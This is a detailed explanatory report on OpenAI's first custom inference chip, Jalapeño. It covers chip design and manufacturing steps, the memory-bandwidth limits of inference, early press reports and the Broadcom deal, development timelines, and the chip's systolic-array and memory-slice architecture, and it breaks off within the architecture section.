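# OpenAI's custom AI chips and where the next generation stood in September 2026

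## How a custom AI chip is designed and made

OpenAI designs its own processors for running language models. By September 2026 it had shown and tested one of them, Jalapeño. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) described a second generation as "deep in development" and said a third was taking shape. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* (2026) reported that on 9 September Harrison Kim, the head of OpenAI Korea, spoke of "joint production and research" with Samsung Electronics on next-generation chips but did not name a specific chip.

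Jalapeño is an accelerator, a data-center processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. It is also an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip designed for one kind of work. The usual alternative is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia and AMD sell. GPUs are more general, so the same one can train a model, run it or simulate the weather.

### What the chip has to do

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers and takes weeks. Inference means running the trained model to answer a request, usually within seconds, and it is the only job OpenAI designed Jalapeño for. That was still unusual at the start of 2026. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Google engineers Ma and Patterson (2026) wrote that nobody had yet designed a GPU or a TPU (Google's own accelerator)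 solely for language-model inference. Inference chips had historically been scaled-down versions of training systems.

Inference has two phases. In prefill the model reads the prompt, all of it at once. In decode it writes the answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each new token depends on everything before it. To avoid redoing old work, the model keeps some intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token so far. This store is the KV cache, and it grows with the conversation. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size for one request:

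bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × 2

The first 2 is there because keys and values are counted separately, and the last 2 is the number of bytes each number takes up. The heads are parallel units within a layer, and the head dimension is how many numbers each head stores per token. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000.

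Weights and cache are too big for the small, fast memory on the processor itself, so the processor has to fetch them from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside it. Suppose the 70 billion weights take 4 bits each, or 35 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, the chip reads every weight once and does about two operations with it, or 140 billion operations in total. *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), puts Jalapeño's memory bandwidth at 15.4 terabytes per second and, in a revised version, its peak arithmetic at 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. At those rates, the arithmetic takes about 0.01 milliseconds and reading the weights takes 2.3 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling the bandwidth would make the chip nearly twice as fast at this task,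 while doubling the arithmetic would make it no faster.

Prefill is limited by arithmetic instead. With a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every token. Reading the weights still takes 2.3 milliseconds, but the arithmetic now takes about 43.

Engineers generalize this with the roofline model, which caps a workload's speed at the lower of two limits. One is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, and the other is its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the workload does per byte it reads. With the figures above, the two limits are equal at about 870 operations per byte, but decode for a single user does only about 4, so memory bandwidth limits its speed.

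Operators can close part of that gap by batching, or answering many requests together so that one reading of the weights serves them all. But each request has its own KV cache, which the chip must also read. With 32 requests of about 4,000 tokens each, the chip reads 35 gigabytes of weights and about 42 gigabytes of cache per step. Each step takes about 5 milliseconds and produces 32 tokens. Total output is then roughly 6,400 tokens per second, compared with 420 for a single request, but each user gets only about 200 per second. These figures are upper limits, because real systems fall short of their peak speeds and large models are spread over many chips. Real systems still face the same tradeoff between total output (throughput) and the wait for each user (latency), and much of the design of an inference chip is an attempt to ease it.

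Hardware trends have made the problem worse. Ma and Patterson calculate that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

### From architecture to volume production

A chip project starts with the architecture. The architects decide how many processing cores the chip will have, how much memory and bandwidth, which number formats it will use, and how chips will connect to one another. They deliver a specification, usually with a software simulator that predicts how fast real models would run. The company that will sell or use the chip normally does this work, and for Jalapeño that was OpenAI. In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes a design that started from its plans for its own models and from its kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip. Shan and colleagues report that the predictions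 of OpenAI's simulator are within 5% of measurements on the hardware.

Engineers then write the design at register-transfer level (RTL), using code in a hardware description language to specify what data each storage element holds and what logic acts on it at every clock tick. As the code is written, engineers also check it for departures from the specification. This verification takes up roughly half of project time, according to the survey in Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). The RTL may come from the customer or from a design partner, a firm that turns a customer's architecture into a manufacturable chip. Often the two share the work, and the partner supplies ready-made blocks. Broadcom saves time partly by extensively reusing its own logic across customers' chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

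It is hard to tell from outside exactly how OpenAI and Broadcom divided the work at this stage. OpenAI did the core design with some help from Broadcom, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* quotes OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, describing AI agents running overnight, hundreds at a time, on verification and on fitting the circuits within timing and area limits. His remarks suggest that OpenAI's own engineers worked on much more than the architecture.

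Physical design turns the code into a layout file that describes the chip's geometry. Software translates the RTL into logic gates, and engineers place millions of them, route the wires and adjust the result until every signal arrives within its clock tick. This is the main part of what the industry calls silicon implementation, which Broadcom handled for Jalapeño. The layout follows the rules of one process node, a particular manufacturing technology at a particular foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs). Moving a chip from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, to Samsung would therefore require engineers to redo the physical design.

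Tape-out is when the finished layout goes to the foundry. It typically costs tens of millions of dollars, and a finished chip comes back about six months later, according to *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*, a Reuters report in The Edge Malaysia. Jalapeño taped out in November 2025. OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out, while Shan and colleagues count about sixteen from the first hires in mid-2024. Both are shorter than the one and a half to two years that Tom's Hardware gives as normal for a new ASIC, but only OpenAI's count is half the normal time or less.

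The foundry, TSMC in this case, builds the circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers. Each wafer holds many copies of the chip, called dies. Some dies always have defects, and the share that work is called the yield. TSMC makes Jalapeño's main die on N3P, one of its 3-nanometer nodes.

A bare die cannot run a language model, because it has no HBM. Packaging puts the die and the memory stacks side by side on a base with very dense wiring. Jalapeño uses CoWoS, TSMC's process for this. Its HBM4 stacks come from a memory maker, which Shan and colleagues think is probably Samsung. Supplying the memory would not make Samsung the foundry for this first chip.

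Bring-up begins when the first packages reach the lab. Engineers power the chips, look for faults and get software running on them. OpenAI had done about three months of this by late August 2026, so the first chips would have arrived around May. That is six months after tape-out, which is consistent with the Reuters estimate.

Engineers nearly always find something to change during bring-up. Each version of the silicon is called a stepping. The first is A0, and a new letter conventionally marks a substantial revision. OpenAI tested Jalapeño on A0 while B0 was already in the factory. Shan and colleagues expect about 25% more performance per watt from B0, which is still the same chip. OpenAI's "Gen 2" is a separate design. A second stepping does not mean that the first went badly. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on ASICs and similar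 chips reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first version was good enough to manufacture. A Siemens verification specialist says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that the figure was 14.4% in 2024 and had historically been around 30%. Siemens sells verification software and has a reason to stress the problem, but even its older figures imply that most such chips need a revision.

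Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, worked with OpenAI on the boards and racks that hold the chips, and Broadcom supplies the Tomahawk switch chips that link the accelerators. Qualification then tests whether the chips and racks hold up under heat, load and long use, and whether the factory can make them consistently. In late August, OpenAI said qualification was still under way.

Volume production comes last and starts slowly. *Meet Jalapeño* (Hertz, 2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, described late 2026 as a time of "small prototype development", with a ramp in 2027 and full output in the first half of 2028. A company that says it "has" a chip may mean anything from a tape-out to racks serving customers, which can be more than two years apart.

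### Why an AI company would take this on

Ho told the podcaster Ben Lorica that the project began when OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wanted to lower the cost of inference (*Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, 2026). One way to do that is to stop paying Nvidia's profit margin, though Broadcom also charges a margin, which Shan and colleagues describe as lower but still high.

A chip's power use may matter more than its price. Shan and colleagues say that data-center power limits OpenAI more than money or floor space does, because a new grid connection takes longer to get than new hardware. If a site has 100 megawatts and can't expect more, switching to a chip that does 50% more work per watt adds as much computing capacity as another 50 megawatts of the old chips would.

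A custom chip can also fit its workload more closely than a GPU, which uses area and power for abilities that inference never needs. A company that runs its own models knows in detail what they require, but how far to specialize the chip is a matter of judgment. Patel and Singh conclude that ASICs are the better choice at scale for stable, high-volume workloads. OpenAI's inference workload certainly has the volume, but it is less clear that it is stable. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured eight types of accelerator and found that the best choice changed with the size of the model, the length of the text and the number of requests in a batch. OpenAI seems to have allowed for such variation, since it built a fairly general inference chip and did not tune it to one model.

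The last motive is bargaining power. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), writes of keeping "credible choice" among suppliers and of "pricing discipline". Having its own chip can help OpenAI negotiate even if the chip never runs most of its work, as long as suppliers believe it could. Axios notes in *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) that OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia and others for training, so the chip cannot help much there. Some of the dependence also shifts to suppliers of packaging and memory. A custom accelerator needs the same advanced packaging and scarce HBM as its competitors, so its owner must compete with Nvidia for both.

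But a custom chip has a large fixed cost. GPU buyers each pay a share of the GPU's development, while the owner of a custom chip pays for all the engineers, design tools, tape-outs and software. If, for illustration, a program costs $500 million and each chip saves $5,000 compared with buying an Nvidia GPU, the program breaks even at 100,000 chips.

Good hardware has failed before because of its software. Golden and colleagues call programmability a main bottleneck for new accelerators, and found that preparing a model to run on one could take up to 5,000 times as long as on a GPU. OpenAI's team had to build its software from scratch, and each new family of models still needs new kernels. But AI now writes much of that code. With its help, the team got three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) running at high performance within two months, even though they were not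 in the chip's original production plan. This is decent evidence that the software risk is smaller than it was.

Once a design has gone to the foundry, delay is the risk that money and AI tools can do least to reduce. The decline in first-silicon success is especially marked among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, a group that includes OpenAI, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. OpenAI's program has slipped at least once. In September 2025, Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reported that a planned rollout had moved from the second quarter of 2026 to the third at the earliest. A late chip also has to compete with newer chips and run models that its architects had to guess at. Jalapeño's basic design was settled by November 2025, and Shan and colleagues expect most of its 2027 output to come at the end of that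 year.

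## From the first reports to the June 2026 unveiling

Two years before Jalapeño's tape-out, OpenAI had not decided whether to build a chip. Reuters' *ChatGPT-owner OpenAI is exploring making its own AI chips* (2023) cited people familiar with the company's plans, who said it had been looking for ways to deal with the chip shortage since at least 2022. Its options included designing its own chip, working more closely with Nvidia and other chipmakers, and buying from more suppliers. OpenAI had gone as far as due diligence on a company it might buy, though Reuters could not learn which one. Industry veterans thought a custom chip could cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Reuters expected the effort to take several years.

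OpenAI declined to comment, as it did on Reuters' two later reports about the program. So until October 2025, most public information about the chip came from anonymous sources.

### Reports from unnamed sources

The first reports of OpenAI's talks with chip designers appeared in mid-2024. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI to design “inference AI” chip with Broadcom and TSMC* (2024) dates a report in The Information about Broadcom to June, while Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI building first custom AI inference chip with TSMC and Broadcom* dates the first reports of such talks to July.

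At the end of October 2024, Reuters' *OpenAI builds first chip with Broadcom and TSMC, scales back foundry ambition* (2024) gave a much fuller account. OpenAI had considered raising money for a network of its own chip factories, but had dropped the idea because of the cost and time involved. It was now working with Broadcom on an inference chip, and through Broadcom had secured capacity at TSMC to make it in 2026, though the sources warned that the date could change. The chip team had about 20 people, and its leaders, including Richard Ho and Thomas Norrie, had built TPUs at Google. OpenAI was still deciding whether to develop or acquire other elements of the design, so the architecture can't have been final.

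In February 2025 a third Reuters report, carried by The Edge Malaysia, said that OpenAI would finish the design in the next few months and then send it to TSMC, a step called tape-out. The team had doubled to 40 people. The chip would use TSMC's 3-nanometer technology, high-bandwidth memory and a systolic array, a grid of arithmetic units that pass numbers from one to the next. If the tape-out went smoothly, OpenAI might test the chip before the end of 2025 and mass-produce it in 2026. TechNode's *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC in first half* (2025), a summary of the same report, restated "the next few months" as the first half of the year.

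The February report confusingly described the chip as "training-focused" but said that OpenAI would use it primarily for running models, on a limited scale. Perhaps the sources meant that the hardware could do both. The 2024 report had already said, correctly, that the chip was for inference.

In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the chip would arrive in 2026 and that OpenAI would keep it for internal use, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI to Launch its First AI Chip in 2026 With Broadcom* (2025). The Information reported that month that the rollout had slipped to the third quarter of 2026 at the earliest. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI might be building its own chip* says its sources attributed the delay to OpenAI wanting more power, sooner, than Broadcom could deliver.

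Also that month, Broadcom told investors that it had a $10 billion order for custom AI chips from an unnamed new customer. Analysts guessed that the customer was OpenAI, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it was, according to Bass and Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI-Broadcom agreement sends shares of chipmaker soaring*.

Those who took OpenAI to be Broadcom's unnamed $10 billion customer were wrong. On 13 October Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip business, appeared on television with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Kawwas said he would love a $10 billion purchase order from Brockman but added, "He has not given me that PO yet" (CNBC's *Broadcom's chip president says mystery $10 billion customer isn't OpenAI* (2025)). The Next Platform's *Broadcom Goes Wide With AI Systems And Takes On The ODMs* objected that this did not strictly answer whether OpenAI was the customer.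 In December Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, named the customer as Anthropic, as Channel Dive reported.

### The agreement of October 2025

The television appearance was the first joint announcement of the program. On the same day, OpenAI and Broadcom said they would deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators designed by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The figure refers to the power the computing equipment draws, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a conventional nuclear plant. Broadcom would start deploying racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. The racks would go into OpenAI's sites and its partners' data centers, and Broadcom's Ethernet equipment would connect the racks.

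OpenAI told Bass and Ghaffary that the Broadcom deal had no investment or stock component, unlike two other agreements that autumn. Nvidia had said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and AMD had given OpenAI an option to buy a stake in AMD. Neither OpenAI nor Broadcom disclosed the price of the chips or how OpenAI would pay for them. Bass and Ghaffary give about $35 billion as the going rate for a gigawatt of AI chips. At that rate, ten gigawatts would cost about $350 billion, but a main purpose of a custom chip is to pay less.

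The documents behind the 10-gigawatt figure were much weaker than the headlines suggested. The announcement refers to "long-standing agreements" on developing and supplying the accelerators. These were evidently contracts, since Morrison Foerster's *MoFo Advises OpenAI on Co-Development* (2025) announced the firm's part in them as OpenAI's lawyers, but their quantities and prices are not public. For the racks, the companies had signed only a term sheet, which sets out the main points of a deal before a full contract and usually commits neither side to complete it.

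Tan said nearly as much on Broadcom's earnings call in December 2025. According to AlphaStreet's transcript, he called the 10 gigawatts "an agreement and alignment of where we're headed" and placed them in 2027, 2028 and 2029, with not much expected in 2026. When an analyst asked whether that meant the agreement was not binding, Tan did not say yes or no. He said the chip program was a separate matter, was "at a very advanced stage" and would have "a committed element".

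The following June, Tan told investors that a contract now covered 1.3 of the 10 gigawatts, for deployment in 2027, according to AllMind's *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Constellation Research's *Broadcom sees Q3 revenue growth of 84%* quotes the same passage. Tan did not specify each party's obligations, but he was listing what each big customer was taking, so the contract probably commits OpenAI to buy 13% of the total. He did not say whether any contract covers the other 8.7 gigawatts.

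### The name "Titan"

In January 2026, TrendForce's *OpenAI Reportedly to Deploy Custom AI Chip on TSMC N3 by End-2026* relayed a report from Taiwan's Commercial Times. The newspaper's unnamed sources called the chip Titan and said OpenAI would launch it, made on TSMC's N3 process, by the end of 2026. Development of a successor, Titan 2, would start in the second half of 2026, and TSMC would make it on A16, a more advanced process.

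The node and the schedule fit Jalapeño, which TSMC makes on a version of N3. The name may be an earlier codename for the same chip, but neither company used it in the June or August announcements, and the story is the only source for it here. The details about the successor seem less reliable, because OpenAI described Gen 2 as "deep in development" on 25 August 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a start in July at the earliest. The A16 claim still matters because it would place the second chip at TSMC rather than Samsung.

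### What OpenAI and Broadcom showed in June 2026

Tan told investors on 3 June 2026 that Broadcom had delivered silicon to OpenAI and was on track for production late in the year. The two companies unveiled Jalapeño on 24 June.

Jalapeño is OpenAI's first chip. OpenAI describes it as its "first Intelligence Processor" and the first accelerator in a platform meant to run over several generations. OpenAI has disclosed no earlier chip, whether finished, abandoned or kept for internal use. Peddie (2026), in *OpenAI's Jalapeño*, likewise describes OpenAI as never having taped out a chip before. The second-generation chip that people discussed in September 2026 is therefore Jalapeño's successor.

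The companies showed pictures of a wafer and a packaged chip but released very little data. Neither gave a clock speed, a power figure, a memory configuration or a benchmark result. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* had to estimate the size of the main die from the memory stacks next to it in the photograph. The estimate was about 840 square millimeters, close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once.

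The companies said that engineering samples in the lab were running machine-learning workloads "at production target frequency and power", including GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, an OpenAI coding model. New chips often work at first only when engineers slow them down or give them extra power, and the companies were saying that these samples needed neither. But they did not say how many samples they had, how long the samples ran without faults, or how fast the model answered. Axios adds that the work resembled answering Codex queries and that, according to OpenAI, the chips had better thermal performance than expected.

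In the announcement, OpenAI said that Jalapeño "will deliver" substantially better performance per watt than the state of the art, but it didn't name the chips it was comparing against. It also promised a technical report in the coming months. OpenAI kept that promise within about two months by publishing benchmark results and presenting the chip at Hot Chips, an annual conference for chip designers.

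OpenAI's text gave the end of 2026 for initial deployment. Tan, quoted in the same text, spoke of "gigawatt scale data centers with Microsoft and other partners beginning in 2026". He was describing when deployment of such data centers would begin, not promising a gigawatt of Jalapeño in 2026, which would have contradicted what he told investors in December. OpenAI told Axios that the real volume would come in 2027, and in August it told Axios to expect a limited number of systems in 2026.

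Broadcom published its own version of the text, with small differences. OpenAI wrote of "what we believe to be" the fastest development cycle ever for a chip of this class, while Broadcom (2026) wrote "what may be". Broadcom also added the usual warning of a listed American company that readers should not rely unduly on forward-looking statements. The risks it listed included dependence on contract manufacturers and on a small number of suppliers, both of which are real risks for this chip.

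OpenAI also left room for the platform to grow beyond inference. It was considering its own training chips, according to Axios, and Ho spoke of trying to "maximize our architecture in different dimensions". Reuters' sources had said in February 2025 that later versions would have broader capabilities.

### Nine months or sixteen

The June announcement is inconsistent about how long the chip took. Its summary says "from design to production in nine months", while the body says nine months from initial design to manufacturing tape-out. The body is right, because Jalapeño was not in production in June 2026. Tan had just said that production would begin late in the year, and OpenAI was still qualifying the chip at the end of August. Broadcom's version has the same mistake in its summary, which suggests that the mistake came from a shared draft. OpenAI's August post, *Jalapeño's first results*,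 mentions only tape-out.

"Initial design" is also vague, but the Hot Chips talk gave a more specific starting point. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), written live from the session, reports about nine months from initial RTL, by which stage the architects have already done much of their work. A slide in the same talk placed the architecture concept in late 2024, a few months before those nine months began.

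Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hires in mid-2024, but the program's start could be dated earlier. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI had been working with Broadcom for 18 months, or since about April 2024. Ho, the head of the program, had joined OpenAI more than a year before the Reuters report of February 2025, so by early 2024 at the latest. Tom's Hardware dates the beginnings of an in-house silicon team to mid-2023 but gives no source.

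Put on one timeline, the accounts look like this:

| Date | Event | Months from tape-out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| By February 2024 | Ho is at OpenAI | at least 21 before | The Edge Malaysia |
| About April 2024 | Work with Broadcom begins | about 19 before | Bass and Ghaffary |
| Mid-2024 | First hires for the chip team | about 16 before | Shan and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | about 12 before | ServeTheHome |
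| About February 2025 | First RTL, counting nine months back | 9 before | ServeTheHome |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 0 | Shan and colleagues |
| Early 2026 | Codex runs, according to OpenAI's slide | perhaps 2 to 4 after | ServeTheHome |
| About late May 2026 | Bring-up begins, counting three months back from late August | about 6 after | Shan and colleagues |
| 24 June 2026 | Samples run at target speed and power | 7 after | OpenAI |
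| End of 2026 | Planned first deployment | about 13 after | OpenAI |

Most of these dates are consistent with each other. Nine months is a fair figure for the time from first RTL to tape-out, and sixteen for the time a new team took to produce a finished design. However, Shan and colleagues also say design work began in mid-2024, while OpenAI's slide shows only a concept by the end of that year. The early work was probably exploratory, given that OpenAI was still deciding in October 2024 which parts of the design to develop itself.

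A second nine-month span adds to the confusion. Shan and colleagues write that they obtained their test results "just 9 months into the program", but those nine months run from tape-out in November 2025 to the tests in August 2026. The two spans are the same length only by coincidence.

The claim to a record is harder to judge, because neither company says which other chips it compared with Jalapeño or when it started counting their development time. Tom's Hardware's norm of one and a half to two years covers designing an ASIC from scratch, so the fairest comparison is with Jalapeño's twelve months from concept to tape-out or sixteen months from the first hires. Both are fast, and remarkably so for a company's first chip. OpenAI credits part of the speed to its own AI models. An estimate of when Gen 2 will arrive also has to include the time after tape-out, which the nine-month figure leaves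 out. Jalapeño takes about 22 months from first RTL to its planned first deployment.

The accounts also differ on when the silicon first ran. OpenAI's slide says Codex was running in early 2026, with ChatGPT "not long after" in ServeTheHome's paraphrase. Shan and colleagues, who tested the chip in OpenAI's lab, describe only three months of work on actual silicon by late August, which would put the start around late May. The usual six-month wait after tape-out fits that date better. A start in February or March would be possible if OpenAI paid TSMC to rush a first batch. The slide may also refer to Codex running on a simulator or an emulator (hardware that imitates a chip before it exists), although ServeTheHome does not say so. OpenAI certainly had silicon by 3 June, when Tan said so. For finished packages, late May looks more likely than early 2026.

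### How the early reports held up

Reuters got the main facts right long before the companies confirmed any of them. In October 2024, it correctly named the design partner, the foundry, the chip's purpose and the year it would first be manufactured. In February 2025, it added the 3-nanometer process, the high-bandwidth memory and the systolic array, which Shan and colleagues later described in detail. The 2023 report's estimate of several years from a decision to a working product has also held up, since the first deployment is planned for a little more than three years after that report.

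Dates more precise than a year were less accurate, and every date that missed was too early. The design was expected to be final within a few months of February 2025, and TechNode had given the first half of that year. It taped out in November, at least four months after that period ended. Tests that might have begun in 2025 began in 2026. The Information gave the third quarter of 2026 "at the earliest", which was not strictly wrong, but OpenAI's own target is now the end of the year.

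The February 2025 forecast is odd for another reason. If OpenAI's count of nine months is right, its engineers were only starting to write RTL in the month when Reuters' sources said the design was nearly finished. A tape-out by June would have left them about four months for work that took nine. OpenAI could conceivably have scrapped a nearly finished design and started again, in which case "training-focused" might refer to the older chip. But no direct evidence supports this, and the chip Reuters described otherwise looks a lot like Jalapeño. It is more likely that the sources meant the architecture was nearly final, or that they were too optimistic.

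The prediction of "mass production in 2026" was partly right. Tan's production start late in the year would literally fit it. But Tan has also described that period as one of small prototype development, and OpenAI expects only a limited number of systems in 2026, which is less than most people would take mass production to mean.

The clearest error in the reporting was attributing the $10 billion Broadcom order to OpenAI, when it belonged to another customer. Bloomberg's sources may have known that OpenAI and Broadcom had a chip program and assumed the order was part of it. Outsiders could easily make this mistake, because Broadcom has few customers of that size and does not usually name them.

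It also helps to count sources rather than articles, because a claim that appears in ten places may rest on two or three people. TechNode and Data Center Dynamics relayed Reuters, Deccan Chronicle relayed a Reuters report on a Financial Times story, and Peddie's account of the 16 months closely follows that of Shan and colleagues. On this record, a report from unnamed sources about who is working with OpenAI and on what kind of chip deserves a fair amount of trust when an outlet has reported it directly from several people. Reports of a specific quarter or dollar figure deserve much less. The story about Titan 2 and A16 comes from one newspaper and concerns a chip that OpenAI has barely described, so what it says about Gen 2 still needs to be checked.

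## How the first chip, Jalapeño, is built

In June OpenAI showed what Jalapeño looks like but revealed almost nothing about how it works. Richard Ho and his colleagues Ravi Narayanaswami and Chris Leary provided most of the missing detail at Hot Chips in late August 2026. Shan and colleagues published a long analysis at the same time, after visiting OpenAI's labs. Nearly all the public figures on the design therefore come from OpenAI, though readers can check many of them against each other with simple multiplication.

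### The package

Jalapeño's package holds one large compute die, six stacks of HBM4 and an I/O chiplet, a small separate die that handles traffic to and from other chips. Tom's Hardware also spotted two dummy dies, which only provide structural support, in OpenAI's photographs. The compute die is close to the maximum size for a single die. TSMC makes it on N3P and the I/O chiplet on N3E, both 3-nanometer nodes.

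According to OpenAI's slides, as reported by ServeTheHome, the chip peaks at 13.4 PFLOP/s (quadrillion operations per second) in the MXFP4 number format. It has 216 GiB of HBM4 memory with 15.4 TB/s of bandwidth, and is rated at 700 watts.

MXFP4 stores each number in 4 bits and adds one 8-bit scale factor for every block of 32 numbers. With 8-bit numbers (MXFP8), Jalapeño's peak drops to 3.4 PFLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). That is a quarter of its 4-bit rate, whereas on many accelerators the 8-bit rate is half the 4-bit rate. A model that loses too much quality at 4 bits would therefore give up three quarters of Jalapeño's peak speed. OpenAI can accept that risk more easily than a company that sells chips to everyone, because it decides which formats its own models use.

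The memory figures are consistent. ComputerBase's *Der erste AI-Chip wirft Nvidia GB300 aus dem P/W-Rennen* (2026) lists six stacks of 36 GiB, which total 216 GiB. Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data pins, so six stacks running at 10 gigabits per second per pin carry 15.4 TB/s. Shan and colleagues infer the same pin speed, which is slightly higher than the 9.6 gigabits per second that Nvidia gets from the HBM4 in Rubin, its newest GPU.

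It is less clear which revision of the chip the 13.4 PFLOP/s peak describes. Shan and colleagues attribute it to B0, which was still in the factory. The A0 chips in OpenAI's lab ran at 1.70 GHz, and according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's engineers said at Hot Chips that they planned to reach 1.80 GHz. If the published peak assumes the faster clock, the A0 chips peak slightly lower, at about 12.7 PFLOP/s.

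Jalapeño's compute per watt is good but not exceptional, at 19 trillion operations per second. One Rubin compute die, of similar size and on the same node, does 17.5 PFLOP/s at 900 to 1,150 watts, or 15 to 19 trillion operations per second per watt. Jalapeño has a much larger lead in memory bandwidth, with 22 GB/s per watt of rated power against about 6 for Nvidia's GB300, from the generation before Rubin. Some of that lead comes from newer memory, since the GB300 still uses HBM3E.

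A die this large has a drawback for decode. The connections to HBM run along the die's edge, so doubling the sides of a square die makes room for four times the arithmetic but only twice the memory bandwidth. *RPU* (2026), a paper that proposes a processor for decode-heavy work, argues that dies of maximum size therefore carry more arithmetic and cache than memory-bound work can use. It also says that today's HBM accelerators allot only 30 to 40% of their power to memory interfaces, which leaves much of the power budget unused during decode. The criticism applies only partly to Jalapeño, because OpenAI also runs prefill on the chip, and prefill needs the arithmetic.

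### Why more bandwidth was not enough

OpenAI's speakers started from an upper limit. If a chip must read all of a model's weights to produce a token, then one user can get at most

tokens per second = chips × bandwidth per chip ÷ bytes of weights

A model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up half a terabyte. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI put the limit for 128 chips, with a combined bandwidth of "more than one petabyte per second", at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second. This is cautious, because 128 chips at 15.4 TB/s each provide nearly two petabytes per second, enough for about 3,900 tokens per second. The limit is higher still for a mixture-of-experts model, because it sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, called experts, so the chips read only some of the weights.

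Real systems run far below these rates. An engineer who writes as zartbot says in *重新设计推理芯片* ("Redesigning the inference chip") that most serving software on Nvidia's B300-class machines delivers 100 to 200 tokens per second per user for a model of this size, about a tenth of the limit. OpenAI acknowledged that its own system also falls well short of the limit.

Much of the gap comes from small fixed delays. Suppose producing one token takes 600 steps, each step needs the result of the one before, and each loses a microsecond to starting up and waiting for data. Those delays add up to 0.6 milliseconds per token, which would cap the speed at about 1,700 tokens per second even if memory were infinitely fast.

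GPUs hide such delays by switching to other work while data is on its way. This works well with a large batch of requests, but zartbot explains that a small batch leaves too little other work to switch to. OpenAI's architects instead tried to shorten the delays, and most of the chip's unusual features result from that.

### The matrix engine

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights and adds up the products. According to Shan and colleagues, Jalapeño does this in weight-stationary systolic arrays, which are grids of cells that each keep one weight in place while the inputs flow past it. The chip-analysis firm TechInsights (2026) draws the same conclusion from OpenAI's patents in its own *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

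A two-by-two grid shows how it works. The top row holds the weights 2 and 1, and the bottom row holds 3 and 4. The top row's input is 5, and the bottom row's is 1.

1. On the first clock tick, the 5 enters the top-left cell. The cell multiplies it by 2, passes the product, 10, down and passes the 5 to the right.
2. On the second tick, the top-right cell multiplies the 5 by 1 and passes 5 down. The 1 enters the bottom-left cell, which multiplies it by 3, adds the 10 from above and puts out 13.
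3. On the third tick, the bottom-right cell multiplies the 1 by 4, adds the 5 from above and puts out 9.

The outputs, 13 and 9, are the correct product. The next pair of inputs can follow one tick behind the first, so once the grid is full, every cell does useful work on every tick. This design saves power because the array loads each weight once for many inputs and moves every other number only to a neighboring cell. Moving a number across a chip can take far more energy than multiplying it.

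The arrangement works best when many tokens pass through before the weights change. During decoding for a single user, only one token passes through before each change, and the grid itself can't fix that.

Large grids also waste capacity when a matrix doesn't divide evenly into them. If a grid has 256 rows and the matrix has 300, the chip needs two passes and uses only 59% of the rows on average. With 64-row grids it needs five passes and uses 94%. Shan and colleagues say that Jalapeño handles smaller shapes than Google's TPU and so avoids the TPU's sudden drops in performance. But with smaller grids, the chip has to feed in more inputs for the same amount of arithmetic, because each input passes through fewer cells.

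ComputerBase describes Jalapeño as internally a classic TPU. That fairly describes its matrix engine, but its memory system is much less conventional. Each core also has a vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, and a 64-bit scalar unit for addresses and control. These units are general enough that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, could port the video game Doom to the chip, where it ran at 36 frames per second.

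### Memory slices and the collective network

On a GPU, any core can read any address in memory, usually through a large L2 cache that all the cores share. Programmers don't have to care much about where data sits, but requests travel farther and compete with one another on the way. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs split the shared cache into two halves, and zartbot estimates that presenting them to the cores as one memory adds 200 to 400 clock cycles of delay.

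OpenAI left out the L2 cache and divided the chip into 64 core slices, each with its own slice of HBM. An even split gives each core slice about 3.4 GiB of memory and 240 GB/s of bandwidth. A core can read its own HBM slice quickly and in a predictable time, but reads from elsewhere take longer. Engineers call this non-uniform memory access (NUMA).

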